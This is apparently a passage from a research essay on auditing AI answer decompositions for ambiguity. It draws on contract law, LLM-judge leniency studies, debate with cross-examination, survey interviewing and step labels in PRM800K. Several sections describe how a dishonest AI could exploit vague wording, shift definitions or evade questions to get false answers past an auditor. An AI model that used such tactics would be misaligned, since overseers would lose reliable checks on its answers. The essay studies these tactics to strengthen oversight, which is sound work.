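Contract law offers a reason to be strict. Under the rule of *contra proferentem*, a court reads an unclear term against the party that supplied it. TransLex's *Interpretation against the party that supplied the term* (2016) sets out the rule as a principle of international business law, and the American Law Institute's *American Restatement 2nd of the Law of Contracts* has a section on it. The United Kingdom's Consumer Rights Act 2015 goes further for consumer contracts. According to Wiki Law School's *Contracts/Contra proferentem*, if a term could have different meanings, the meaning most favourable to the consumer prevails.

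Reading an answer in the way least favourable to its writer amounts to the strict rule, because an answer that is right on its worst reading is right on all of them. The legal reasoning might therefore apply to an auditor too. University of Waterloo's *Contra proferentem* reports the British judge Lord Mustill's 1996 explanation that people who propose the wording of an agreement can be expected to look after their own interests. He reasoned that if the wording leaves it unclear whether they were meant to have some benefit, they probably weren't, since otherwise they would have made it clear.

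Mustill's reasoning applies well to a child that wants its answer to pass, because such a child would state a true and useful claim plainly if it had one. Unclear wording is therefore some evidence that it doesn't. Unlike the argument for charity, this one gets stronger as the auditor becomes more suspicious of the child. Strict reading also gives an honest child in training a reason to write more precisely next time.

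The reasoning holds only if the child could have written more clearly and was responsible for the unclear words. In a tree, the child often isn't responsible for them. In a decision quoted in the Waterloo handout, the judges complained that the legal maxim is itself ambiguous because it doesn't specify who "puts forward" the wording. For example, a strict auditor who fails "Design A" penalizes the child for the parent's careless question.

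Courts are also more cautious with the rule than a strict auditor would be. The TransLex version applies only where doubts remain after interpretation. Under a 1998 California decision quoted in Justia's *CACI No. 320. Interpretation*, the rule applies only if the other rules of interpretation fail to remove the uncertainty, and it has particular force in contracts that one side imposes on the other. Leib and Thel (2016) collect decisions in which courts in Florida and New Jersey use the rule as a last resort, as well as a 1993 decision in which a federal court in New Jersey took a different view.

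An auditor could copy the more cautious practice by discarding the readings that don't fit the context and then being strict about the rest. This helps when only one reading is left, but the strict auditor would still fail the honest primes tree, even though it is correct. The parent's addition implies that 5 belongs to exactly one range, which rules out two of the four readings. On one of the remaining two, 5 belongs to the upper range, and both subanswers are wrong.

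Even lawyers disagree about why the rule is justified. In *Flipping the Script*, Horton writes that courts have struggled to explain it and that American states had begun to abandon its strict form. He thinks abandoning it is a mistake, and describes how companies benefited from their own unclear drafting as a result. Some courts had refused to let customers sue a company as a group because its standard contract was ambiguous, so each customer's case would need separate evidence about its meaning. A child could benefit in the same way if every ambiguous answer obliged the auditor to start a long investigation and the auditor could complete only a few.

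### Honest writers are ambiguous too

The debate researchers considered a rule that would make a debater lose for arguing ambiguously, but rejected it because the honest debater will inevitably say ambiguous things too. In their physics debates, even a phrase as simple as "the displacement due to the iceberg" had many reasonable meanings. "The iceberg" might or might not include the air. "The displacement" could be the volume of ice below the waterline, the larger volume that corresponds to the weight of the ice, or the displaced air, since the iceberg is very slightly buoyant in the atmosphere. Any of these differences could decide whether a statement was correct.

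Here the writer couldn't have been much clearer, so Mustill's reasoning doesn't apply. A failed node is also weak evidence of dishonesty if honest children write ambiguously almost as often as dishonest ones, because a strict auditor then fails both at almost the same rate. Strictness works better when precise wording is easy, as it is for ranges of numbers. The honest primes tree would have passed if its author had written "greater than 5 and at most 10".

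### How false alarms add up

False alarms matter more when a tree has to pass at every node. Suppose the auditor fails each sound node with probability f, independently of its verdicts on other nodes. It then passes all n nodes of a sound tree with probability (1 − f)^n, so it fails the tree with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n.

If a strict auditor wrongly fails 5% of sound nodes (f = 5%), the chance that all 20 nodes of a sound tree pass is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the auditor fails the tree 64% of the time. To bring this down to 10%, the auditor would need an f of about 0.5%, or one false alarm in every 190 sound nodes. That is a very demanding standard for people reading ordinary prose.

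Checking only a sample doesn't remove the problem, because n is then the number of nodes in the sample. In the earlier example, if 5% of the answers are wrong, an auditor who recognises every error has about a 95% chance of finding at least one in 60 draws. If the tree is sound but the auditor raises false alarms on 5% of nodes, the chance of at least one false alarm in 60 draws is the same. The auditor would see about three failed nodes in each case and couldn't tell the two trees apart by counting failures.

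In practice, verdicts on different nodes aren't independent. If a sound tree uses one unclear word throughout, the auditor may object to it everywhere or nowhere, and the chance of failing the tree could stay close to 5%. If the nodes contain different unclear words, the chance could be higher than the formula gives. With f = 5% and 20 nodes, it can be anywhere from 5% to 100%, depending on how the false alarms overlap. Developers who want the true figure have to measure it on whole trees they know to be sound.

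### How lenient model judges are

When the auditor is a language model, developers may not know which rule it follows. In the "previous dose" experiment, for example, models often took the reading that a field label suggested, even when the use called for another. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, measured whether such judges tend to be lenient or strict. They had 10 models judge 600 answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote to very difficult exam questions. Each judge saw the question, the answer and the reference answer, and marked the answer correct or incorrect. Each model was tested with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 60 judge designs.

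The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, but they differed in the kind of mistake they made. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it passed a wrong answer. Leniency was 81.3% with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest. Multiplying these shares by the total number of errors gives the following counts, each out of 12,000 verdicts.

| Prompt | Wrong answers passed | Right answers failed | All errors |
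|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction only | 330 | 76 | 406 |
| With more instructions and four examples | 283 | 103 | 386 |
| With detailed principles, steps and more examples | 249 | 226 | 475 |

The longest prompt prevented 81 wrong passes but added 150 wrong failures, so its strictness caused more errors than it prevented. Some of those failures may have been defensible, though. The prompt included an instruction to fail an answer for one critical error in its reasoning, even if the final result looked plausible. The correct verdicts for most items came from a vote among the judge designs, two thirds of which didn't have this instruction, so a judge that followed it could be counted as wrong. Of the 226 wrong failures, 139 were on items where at least 90% of the designs, but not all, had agreed on a verdict.

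Switching models made an even larger difference than changing the prompt. Leniency ranged from 41.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 97.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The Gemini judge assessed answers from another Gemini model, so Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that it may have favoured its own model family. Reducing reasoning effort had almost no effect on accuracy or leniency.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also report results for 47 "ambiguous" items, meaning those on which fewer than 90% of the judge designs agreed and which the researchers then settled by hand. Nobody checked whether these items had two admissible readings, and judges can also disagree because the mathematics is hard. On these items, two designs that differed only in the model gave opposite verdicts 36.5% of the time on average, compared with 4.1% over all 600 items. The gap is partly due to the researchers selecting the items for disagreement,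 but the result does show that the choice of model often decides the verdict on contested items. An auditor of underspecified nodes would probably meet more such cases, usually without a reference answer.

Developers can also make a judge strict on purpose. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. To label many steps in subjects from law to biology, they had the language model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct look for the first bad step in each solution. Its instructions define a bad step as one that is incorrect, off-topic, unproductive or hard to verify. The model must mark a step bad if checking it would take extensive effort, such as detailed calculations or obscure references, even if the step may be true.

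This rule is about effort rather than ambiguity, but like a strict reading, it puts the burden on the writer, who has to make the step easy to check. An ambiguous step will often fail, since working through several readings takes effort. The resulting label doesn't distinguish a false step from a true but poorly explained one. PRM800K, an earlier set of human labels for mathematics, could partly preserve that distinction with a neutral label.

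Zeng and colleagues checked some of the labels by hand, using 30 questions, each with one solution labelled correct and two labelled faulty. They agreed with 83% of the "correct" labels and 70% of the "faulty" ones, so the "faulty" labels were less reliable. Some of the "faulty" labels they disagreed with may not have been false alarms, because a solution could contain an error at a different step from the one the labeller chose.

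Removing both the definitions of good and bad steps and the reference answer cut agreement on the first group from 83% to 7%. The labeller then objected to nearly all the solutions that people had accepted. In the exam-question study, longer instructions made judges stricter, but here the judge with less guidance was by far the harsher, so the length of a prompt is a poor guide to how strict a judge will be. Because the definitions and the reference answer were removed together, the result doesn't show which of them had kept the labeller from being so strict, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the rule about effort.

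The finished model was useful despite these noisy labels. Zeng and colleagues gave it 16 solutions to each question and weighted each solution's vote by the score of its weakest step. This raised accuracy to 61.2%, from 57.2% with a plain majority vote. Judging a solution by its weakest step resembles requiring every node to pass, but false alarms do less harm when solutions are compared with each other. Scoring all 16 too low by the same amount doesn't change their order, but an auditor who has to accept or reject a single tree has no others to compare it with.

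## Asking the answerer what it meant

An auditor who reads charitably or strictly has to consider every admissible reading. Asking the child which one it meant is often easier. If ten words have two meanings each, ten clear replies reduce the 1,024 joint readings to one.

A child can report only what it meant, though, and whether its answer is right depends on how the parent uses it. Asking the child therefore helps only if the auditor also checks that the reply fits how the parent uses the answer.

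### A query in six steps

A careful query could run as follows:

1. Search the node, the nodes around it and any definitions for text that settles the meaning.
2. If nothing does, write down the competing readings and the verdict on each. If the verdicts agree, there is no need to ask.
3. Ask a question that doesn't reveal which reply would pass.
4. Record the question and the reply word for word.
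5. Apply the reply to every node that uses the term in the same way, including the parent's.
6. Rate those nodes.

In the false tree of primes, where the parent adds 3 and 2 to get 5, nothing defines "between". A neutral question would be "Which whole numbers does each range include?" Asking "You didn't count 5 twice, did you?" would reveal to the child that counting it twice means failure.

The fifth step matters most. Suppose three auditors each check one node and ask their own question. The child tells the first that the lower range includes 5 and tells the second that the upper range includes 5, so both counts are right. It tells the third that the ranges don't overlap, so the addition is right too. All three nodes pass, but the total is still wrong. The auditors have used three queries to get the same result they would have got by reading charitably.

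If the same reply must apply to all three nodes, the false tree fails whatever the reply is, because no single reading makes all three correct. The honest tree, with counts of 3 and 1, passes once its author explains that 5 belongs only to the lower range.

Checking the parent against the child's reply also catches errors that the child didn't make. In the transit tree, the child that answered "Design A" would reply that it meant construction costs. Its own node would then pass, but the parent's forty-year comparison would fail, and an auditor who checked only the child's node would miss that failure.

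A reply about a word's meaning may not apply to every use of the word, because a word can properly mean different things in different places. "Cost" might mean the cost of the whole system in one node and the cost of a single depot in another. The auditor should therefore record which passages a reply covers. If the child says a word changed meaning between a premise and the conclusion that rests on it, the auditor has to check whether the conclusion still follows.

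### Live child, snapshot or copies

The auditor can put the question to the child as it is now, to a snapshot of it, or to several copies that can't communicate with each other.

A live child may know what the auditor is checking and can tailor its reply to the challenge. One reader of the 2019 debate research compared this to a guessing game in which a player claims to have a word in mind. Whenever the guesser gets close, the player switches to another word that fits all the earlier answers, so the answers stay consistent even though the player never settled on a word.

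An answerer that is still available to question can also avoid answering. In an early debate that Barnes and colleagues describe, the honest side asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of an iceberg varied from place to place. To avoid answering, the dishonest debater pretended not to understand "varying" and asked a question of their own. Judges found it hard to keep track of which questions the debaters had answered.

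A snapshot has only the information the child had when it wrote the answer. This is easy to arrange for a language model if developers have kept the model and the text it had seen. They can run it again up to the end of its answer and add the auditor's question. The snapshot can't tell which node is under attack unless the question reveals it. A child that expects an audit could still choose a convenient definition while writing, but this does little harm, because the definition then applies to the whole tree, and no definition makes the false tree correct.

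The child may never have chosen a meaning, so one copy might give a definite reply that another would contradict. Asking several copies separately can reveal this. If a child would say half the time that the upper range includes 5, the chance that ten copies all give the same reply is 2 × (1/2)^10, or about 0.2%. If it would say so 90% of the time, the chance rises to about 35%.

Disagreement between copies is evidence that the answer had no settled meaning. It doesn't prove dishonesty, since copies of an honest child that never thought about the number 5 would also disagree. Agreement isn't conclusive either, because the copies share their training and all ten might now favour a convention that the child didn't apply when it counted.

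### Cross-examination in debate

Barnes and colleagues built snapshots into the rules of their debates. In each round, each debater argues for their position in two to four subclaims, using at most 250 characters, and then objects to parts of the other's argument in at most 250 more. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it, and one challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. The debate ends when no challenged objections remain or it reaches a fixed depth. The judge then decides mainly on the last and narrowest dispute. To test the rules under bad conditions, the researchers let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

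Instead of making an argument, a debater may cross-examine. The debater picks an earlier claim, objection or cross-examination answer and writes a question of up to 200 characters. A copy of the opponent, in its state just after writing that text, replies in up to 200 characters. This happens outside the main debate. The debater may ask several times, perhaps ten, and choose which reply to show the judge, who reads only the exchanges that a debater quotes.

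An auditor should be wary of picking out a single reply the way a hostile questioner could. If an honest child's copies misunderstand a question 5% of the time, ten copies will produce at least one stray reply about 40% of the time, and a hostile questioner could present it as a contradiction. An auditor has no side to argue, so it can count all ten replies.

The researchers' sample debate starts from a claim that there are 9 primes up to 20 and narrows to the claim that there are 5 up to 10, which adds a count up to 5 to a count between 5 and 10. The honest debater asks what "between 5 and 10" means in terms of the signs <, > and =. The dishonest debater replies that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. The two ranges now meet without overlapping, but the second count is false, so the honest debater objects that there is only one prime in that range. The judge only has to decide whether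 this objection is correct. If the dishonest debater had included 5 in both ranges, the honest debater would have attacked the addition for counting 5 twice.

The iceberg debate works the same way. The dishonest debater claims that the iceberg sinks lower as air escapes, so its displacement increases and water spills. The honest debater asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the volume of ice and air below the waterline or only the volume of ice. There are three cases:

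- The most common reply is that it means only the ice. The honest debater quotes this and attacks the last step, because the water spills only if the total displacement increases.
- The most common reply is that it means the ice and the air. The honest debater attacks the first step, because the air doesn't sink lower in the water. It escapes.
- The dishonest debater refuses to answer or rejects both options. The honest debater rephrases the question to meet the stated concerns, and then quotes the replies to show that the opponent is being evasive.

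The third case is less certain than the others. Barnes and colleagues say only that they hope this response will work, and the response depends on the judge being able to tell evasion from a fair complaint about the question.

Cross-examination forces commitment because the copy has to answer without knowing which part of the argument its opponent will attack. If its replies are consistent, they fix one meaning, under which some part of the argument is false. If they are inconsistent, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. A debater who won't say whether a claim is true can't easily build on it later, because the honest debater can quote the refusal.

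### From PSPACE to NEXP

Barnes and colleagues also claim that cross-examination lets debate settle more problems in theory. In the mathematical model, the judge is a fast algorithm and the debaters have unlimited computing power. Without cross-examination, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. It can't settle problems outside PSPACE, because a computer could find the winner by searching through the possible debates one at a time, which takes only about as much memory as one transcript.

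With cross-examination, the claimed limit rises to NEXP, a class that includes problems where the proof of a correct "yes" is far too long for the judge to read. For a problem of size 50, the proof could have about 2^50 lines, or more than a quadrillion.

Suppose the long computation whose states are too large for the judge to read has about a million steps, and the dishonest debater misstates its result. The honest debater wants to split the computation in half, find the half with the mistake, and repeat. Twenty splits would reduce a million steps to one, but without cross-examination the loose descriptions of the states prevent this.

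With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a copy of the dishonest debater from the start of the debate for any single digit of any state. These copies don't know where the honest debater will attack, so their usual replies form a complete record of the computation, fixed before the debate began. If the record's result is false, it must contain a false step. The honest debater traces the record to that step, which involves few enough digits for the judge to check. If the dishonest debater then changes one of those digits, the early copies' replies contradict the change.

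An auditor could use the same idea on a smaller scale. A child's definitions may be too long to read in full, but if snapshots answer consistently, the auditor can ask only about the part a node depends on. To identify that part, the honest debater in the theory has to predict what the opponent's copies will say, but an auditor who knows less than the child usually can't make that prediction.

### What the researchers and their readers doubted

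The researchers thought some dishonest strategy might still defeat cross-examination, probably by mixing evasion and inconsistency. They also suspected that the game has no equilibrium, meaning that whatever strategies the two sides use, at least one side has a reason to change its own. A debater's copies need to give matching replies that the opponent, who is also a copy, doesn't expect.

They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, in which teammates lose unless they make the same move and have no way to coordinate in secret. If a team settles on rock, the other team predicts this and plays paper, but if teammates vary their moves, they fail to match. Training under such rules might never stabilize. The problem should be smaller in a plain audit, where the child has no opponent to outguess, although it could still learn which definitions auditors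 tend to accept.

Cross-examination also doesn't help when an argument is too large or confusing for either side. One of the researchers played both sides of a question about water squirting from two pipes. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. The honest side was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't find the faulty step.

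In later experiments, the team found that dishonest debaters could often construct arguments like this deliberately. Their simplest example is about a huge number whose factors nobody knew. An honest debater can prove that the number has smaller prime factors without finding them. A dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that there is no such factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without making progress on finding the factors. Asking the dishonest debater what it meant wouldn't help, because the wording is already clear.

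The formal argument assumes that the honest debater knows how the dishonest one would reply, because they are copies of each other. A reader objected that identical copies could each reasonably focus on their own side of the debate and know little about the other's. One of the researchers replied that the intuitive idea was to run both debaters on one shared model, so that they also share its internal calculations, but did not specify the details.

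Another reader pointed out that some disputes, such as whether viruses are alive, have no right answer because the question contains a vague term. A snapshot asked about such a term can still draw a boundary, but it may be arbitrary.

Readers found the clearest flaw in a version of the rules for human debaters, who can't be copied. Each debater has a partner who leaves the room. If debater A suspects that B has adjusted a reply to suit the later argument, B's partner reads the debate up to the passage in question, including B's private notes, and gives their own reply. A's partner then sees both replies and guesses which one B's partner gave. If the guess is right, A's team wins the whole debate.

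A blind guess is right half the time, so a team that expects to lose should issue a challenge even if it suspects nothing. One proposed repair was to ask a yes-or-no question and let A win if B and B's partner disagree. But A could choose a question so obscure and irrelevant that two honest partners might easily answer it differently, and B's team could agree to always say yes. A reader suggested countering that agreement by randomly reversing the question for one partner, so that consistent partners would have to give opposite answers. An auditor can use the same method when questioning copies of an AI system.

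In the other version for people, if a debater gives an unexpected answer under cross-examination, both debaters go back to the round in question, confirm the answer, and replay the debate from there. This lets the opponent respond to the confirmed meaning, but it relies on good faith, because a losing debater could keep sending the debate back to avoid finishing it.

### What later debate work changed

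Some later work took up the problem of oversized arguments. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras criticise the original framework for assuming that the honest side can simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues set out how debate could support an argument that an AI system doing research inside a company won't sabotage it. They rely on a new protocol that they believe avoids the problem of hidden flaws, provided that small changes in the probabilities fed into a computation don't change its result much. If that condition fails, the protocol is less useful because it gives no answer, but it doesn't give a false answer.

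The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes debates that replace the fixed rounds with an unstructured dialogue between the debaters and the judge, which it presents as a departure from earlier work. The judge may find one debater clearer and more cooperative but still put the odds at 50–50 if that debater hasn't fully answered the judge's questions. This keeps pressure on evasive debaters, but they answer while the debate is still going and can see which reply would help them.

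### Survey interviewers who may explain a question

None of the debate research measured how much a clarifying exchange improves accuracy, but survey researchers have measured this with people. In *Does Conversational Interviewing Reduce Survey Measurement Error*, Schober and Conrad (1997) challenged the usual practice of having interviewers read identical words to respondents and leave them to interpret the meaning. *How Interviewers’ Conversational Flexibility Affects the Accuracy of Survey Data*, an earlier account of their experiment by Conrad and Schober, gives the design and main figures.

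Twenty-two interviewers from the US Census Bureau conducted 43 telephone interviews, each with 12 questions from government surveys. Respondents answered about invented situations, shown in floor plans, receipts and short texts, so the researchers knew the right answers. Half the situations fitted the question plainly and half were complicated. For example, a respondent asked how many half bathrooms a house has might see a room with only one fixture. The room doesn't count because the official definition requires two fixtures, but the question doesn't include that definition.

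All the interviewers learned the official definitions. Half could only repeat the question or ask neutral follow-up questions, such as how the respondent understood it. The others read the question as written and could then explain it however they liked, whether or not the respondent asked for help.

| Interviewer | Right answers, plain cases | Right answers, complicated cases | Median interview length |
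|---|---|---|---|
| May not explain | 97% | 28% | 3.41 minutes |
| May explain | 98% | 87% | 11.47 minutes |

Explaining the question raised accuracy in complicated cases by 59 percentage points and more than tripled the length of the interview. Interviewers gave explicit guidance in about two thirds of cases, and only 7% of those included any inaccurate guidance. In complicated cases, respondents asked for help 39% of the time, and interviewers volunteered it another 51% of the time.

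Some of the extra time was avoidable, because the interviewers were new to the definitions and some read long ones aloud in full. Schober, Conrad and Fricker therefore tested three more limited rules with 66 new respondents in *When and How Should Survey Interviewers Clarify Question Meaning?* Two groups of interviewers explained a term only when a respondent explicitly asked, one by reading the official definition and the other in their own words. A third group could also volunteer an explanation, but had to read it from the script.

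These interviews had median lengths of 7.4 to 7.8 minutes, and their accuracy in complicated cases fell between the earlier extremes. Across all five kinds of interview, accuracy rose by about 7 points with each extra minute. Schober and colleagues conclude that the timing of a definition may matter more than its wording. They also found that respondents don't always ask for help when they need it.

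The method also seems to help outside the laboratory. For *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*, Conrad and Schober (2000) had interviewers call 227 people at home twice, about a week apart, with the same ten questions about their housing and purchases. The first interview was strict for everyone. In the second, interviewers could explain the questions to 109 people but not to the other 118. The 109 changed their answers more often, and their reasons fitted the official definitions more closely. The researchers had no independent records of the respondents' homes and purchases, so they couldn't measure accuracy directly.

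*Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?* (West, Conrad and colleagues, 2018) tested free explanation in a national face-to-face survey. Explanation again improved the answers. It also didn't substantially increase the differences between interviewers, which matters because a common objection to free explanation is that answers may come to depend on who conducts the interview.

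In these experiments, the interviewer knows the intended meaning and explains it to the person answering, as a parent might explain a subquestion to a child before the child replies. An auditor instead asks the answerer to explain an answer it has already given. The experiments are therefore better evidence for clarifying questions early than for repairing answers later.

They do show that one side can misread a plain question without either side noticing. Government agencies had pretested all of these questions, yet respondents still got most of the complicated cases wrong when nobody explained the terms. An auditor who waits for the child to report a problem would probably miss many misreadings too, so the auditor should look for competing readings even when the child sounds sure.

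The accuracy figures depend on conditions that an AI child may not meet. The respondents had no reason to mislead anyone, and official definitions determined the correct answer to every question. An interviewer could safely reveal the definition, but an auditor who revealed the passing definition to a dishonest child would be telling it how to pass. The time figures don't apply directly either, because a model can reply in seconds and a developer can question ten copies at once. A human auditor would still need considerable time to prepare the questions and work through the replies.

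### Looking up before asking

An auditor can avoid some queries by searching the surrounding text, as the first step of the protocol requires. *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities* (Nair and Anish, 2026) automates a similar search to clarify software requirements. One of its examples is a requirement for "real-time" analytics, which could mean updates every millisecond to an engineer, every minute to an administrator, and every hour or day to a manager.

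Their system has a language model pick out ambiguous terms and write a clarifying question about each one. For each question, it retrieves the five most relevant passages from the requirements document and has the model judge whether any answers the question. If the document answers every question about a requirement, the system treats the requirement as clear. Otherwise, it retrieves passages from three collections of Wikipedia articles, which stand in for readers with different levels of knowledge. If the passages differ too much, it marks the requirement as ambiguous and suggests a clearer version, which a human analyst must approve.

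Nair and Anish tested this on two transport specifications with 288 requirements in total. Experts had marked 76 as ambiguous, after being told to leave out anything the document itself could resolve. So even a thorough search of these documents would leave about a quarter of the requirements unclear. With the best of four models, the system's recall, averaged over the ambiguous and clear requirements, was about 75%. It missed a requirement to derive "pothole severity" from vehicle data because the model detected no ambiguity in it. For another requirement, it generated a good question about "data submission errors", but the Wikipedia passages were vague in similar ways, and the system treated them as agreeing.

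General reference works can suggest what a term usually means, but not which meaning a particular author intended. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of uncertainty in AI agents that serve customers. An agent that doesn't know what to do next may be unsure what the user wants, which only the user can settle, or unsure about the facts, which it can look up.

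Their system writes down several plausible interpretations of the user's goal. For each interpretation k, it estimates a probability distribution p_k over the agent's next actions. With H for entropy, a measure of how uncertain a distribution is, and p̄ for the average of the distributions, it calculates:

- uncertainty about the goal = H(p̄) − the average of H(p_k)
- uncertainty about the facts = the average of H(p_k)

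If the agent's uncertainty about the goal is above a set threshold, it asks the user. If not, but its uncertainty about the facts is above a separate threshold, it looks something up. Otherwise it acts.

The same calculation works for an auditor deciding whether to pass or fail a node. Suppose "Design A" certainly passes if "cost" means construction and certainly fails if it means forty years of costs, and both readings are equally likely. Averaged over the two readings, the distribution is 50–50, which is one bit of entropy, while each reading on its own leaves no uncertainty. The whole bit is therefore uncertainty about meaning, so the auditor should ask. If the auditor had no cost figures and would be guessing on either reading, the whole bit would be uncertainty about the facts, and asking what "cost" means wouldn't yet settle anything.

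Li and colleagues tested the system on simulated customer-service tasks for a retailer and an airline. They also tested versions that could only ask or only look things up.

| Version | Success, retail | Success, airline | Average success | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 16.8% | 18.0% | 17.4% | 28.9 |
| Can only ask the user | 24.3% | 26.0% | 25.2% | 23.2 |
| Can only look things up | 15.7% | 30.0% | 22.9% | 30.7 |
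| Chooses between them | 27.0% | 29.3% | 28.2% | 21.3 |

The version that chose between them had the best average and took the fewest steps, but the margins are small. On the 115 retail tasks, its lead over asking alone was about three tasks. The customer was played by a language model instructed to answer precise and relevant questions, so the results are weak evidence about a respondent who wants to hide something.

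Li and colleagues analyzed 19,022 steps from these tasks and found that the uncertainty was about facts in the world in 89.1% of cases and about what the user wanted in 10.9%. Even so, when both kinds of uncertainty are high, their system asks the user first, because the facts worth looking up may depend on what the user meant.

This is compatible with the advice to search before asking, because that search is for the meaning of "cost". The auditor looks for a definition in the tree first, since finding one makes a query unnecessary. Checking the actual costs should wait until the meaning is settled. Otherwise, the auditor may spend an hour confirming construction prices when the parent needed the total over forty years.

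## Flagging a step instead of rating it

The auditor can't always settle a node's rating with a query. Copies of the child may contradict each other, or the developers may not have kept a snapshot to question. The auditor can then guess, or record that the node has no rating yet and explain why.

A pass or fail rating doesn't show how close the decision was. In the transit tree, an auditor who passes "Design A" after worrying about whether "cost" includes maintenance leaves the same record as one who never noticed the problem. A flag records the doubt, but it helps only if the next person can tell what the doubt was about.

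### Three meanings of a flag

An auditor who flags a node may mean "I can't tell". The node might be clear to a transit engineer, but this auditor doesn't know enough about track capacity or has run out of time. Rewriting the node wouldn't help, because it needs a different auditor.

An auditor may also flag a node because several ratings are reasonable. The auditor understands the node and knows what rating each reading would get, as with "Design A". A better-qualified auditor couldn't choose between the readings either, because the choice depends on how the parent uses the answer. Somebody who can see the parent's node has to decide.

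The auditor may also flag a node because it is defective as written. For example, the question may refer to a missing table, or the answer may break off mid-sentence. No reading of the text gives the parent something it can use, so whoever wrote it has to repair it.

If the audit form has a single box marked "unclear", all of these cases get the same flag. An expert may then spend an hour on a node whose only problem is a missing table, and a child may be asked to rewrite an answer that was already clear.

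### What a useful flag records

A flag on "Design A" could read as follows:

- Term: "costs less", in the parent's question.
- If it means the price of construction: the answer is right.
- If it means construction plus forty years of maintenance: the answer is wrong.
- What would settle it: which costs the parent compares.
- Who should act: an auditor with access to the parent's node.

The second auditor can finish this in a minute. Without the two verdicts, that auditor would have to recheck the costs of both designs.

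Detailed flags can also expose an error that no single auditor could see. Suppose three auditors each check one node of the false tree of primes, where the parent adds 3 and 2 to get 5. The first records that "3 primes between 0 and 5" is right if that range includes 5. The second records that "2 primes between 5 and 10" is right if that range includes 5. The third records that the addition is right if exactly one of the ranges includes 5. These conditions can't all hold, so anyone who collects the three flags can reject the tree without rereading it or questioning the child.

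In the honest tree, with counts of 3 and 1, the three recorded conditions can all hold, so the tree passes. The flags produce the same result as the shared-reading rule, although each auditor has read only one node.

This works only if every auditor notices the ambiguity. If one of the three passes a node without comment, the other two flags are compatible and no longer reveal the contradiction. The auditors must also describe the readings clearly enough for someone to match them across flags. In an audit that samples a few nodes from a large tree, flags will rarely come from the same parent and its children, so a flag on one node is a good reason to sample its neighbours too.

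Somebody also has to be responsible for each flag. The parent has usually used the answer already, and logging a flag doesn't change that. Until someone resolves the flag, any part of the top answer that depends on the flagged node is unconfirmed.

### The neutral label in PRM800K

OpenAI built an early version of such a flag into PRM800K, a set of human labels for mathematics that came before VersaPRM. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label the steps of solutions from a model based on GPT-4 as positive, negative or neutral. The training set has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

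In the main text of Lightman and colleagues' paper, a neutral label indicates ambiguity. A labeller might use it for a step that is subtly misleading, or for a poor suggestion that is still technically valid. The researchers allowed it so they could put off deciding how to handle ambiguity. When scoring solutions later, they could count neutral steps as either positive or negative.

The appendix on labelling instructions defines the neutral label differently. A neutral step is appropriate, reasonable and correct, and contains only computations that are easy to verify. A positive step also makes progress towards the solution, so the neutral label marks a lack of progress rather than ambiguity.

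The two definitions conflict on some steps. A correct restatement of the problem is neutral according to the appendix, but in the main text a step is positive if it is "correct and reasonable". A subtly misleading step is neutral according to the main text but probably negative according to the appendix, which requires a neutral step to be reasonable. The label meant for ambiguous steps is therefore underspecified. The appendix is probably the better guide to how steps were labelled, since it summarises the labellers' instructions.

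Lightman and colleagues discarded the labels from tasks that a labeller was unable to complete, so the model learned nothing from the steps that labellers could not judge. They also discarded the labels they had used for quality control. Together, the two groups made up more than a quarter of the original 1,085,590 labels.

The reward model they trained on the rest gives each step a probability of being positive, neutral or negative. To score a step, they used the positive probability alone or added the neutral probability to it. To score a whole solution, they multiplied its step scores or took the lowest one. They tested all four combinations on 500 problems with 1,860 solutions each, and counted how often the top-scoring solution had the correct final answer.

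| | Product of the step scores | Lowest step score |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as positive | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Neutral counts as negative | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The largest difference is 0.8 percentage points, or 4 problems out of 500. Counting neutral steps as positive gained 4 problems when a solution's score was the product of its step scores, and lost 1 when it was the lowest step score. Lightman and colleagues call the differences minor and count neutral steps as positive in the rest of the paper.

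How an auditor treats ambiguous steps can still change its verdict on a solution. The test only used the scores to rank solutions to the same problem, and, as with VersaPRM, a change that lowers all the scores alike doesn't change the ranking. Suppose a solution has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of being positive, 8% neutral and 2% negative. If neutral counts as positive, the solution scores 0.98^10, or about 82%. If neutral counts as negative, it scores 0.90^10, or about 35%. An auditor with one tree and a pass mark of 50% would accept the solution in the first case and reject it in the second.

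With 1,860 solutions to choose from, at least one correct solution probably contains few doubtful steps. If the labellers followed the appendix, most neutral steps were correct, so the test compared two ways of treating slow steps and provides little evidence about ambiguous ones.

Later labelling dropped the third label. In another experiment in the same paper, Lightman and colleagues used the large reward model to label solutions for training smaller ones. They marked a step incorrect if the large model gave it more than a 20% chance of being negative, and correct otherwise, even if the large model rated it almost certainly neutral. In 2025, VersaPRM's labeller instead marked hard-to-verify steps as bad. Two-way labels are simpler to collect and train on, but they require a decision about ambiguous steps during labelling, and nobody can reverse that decision later from the labels alone.

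### Marking every reasonable rating

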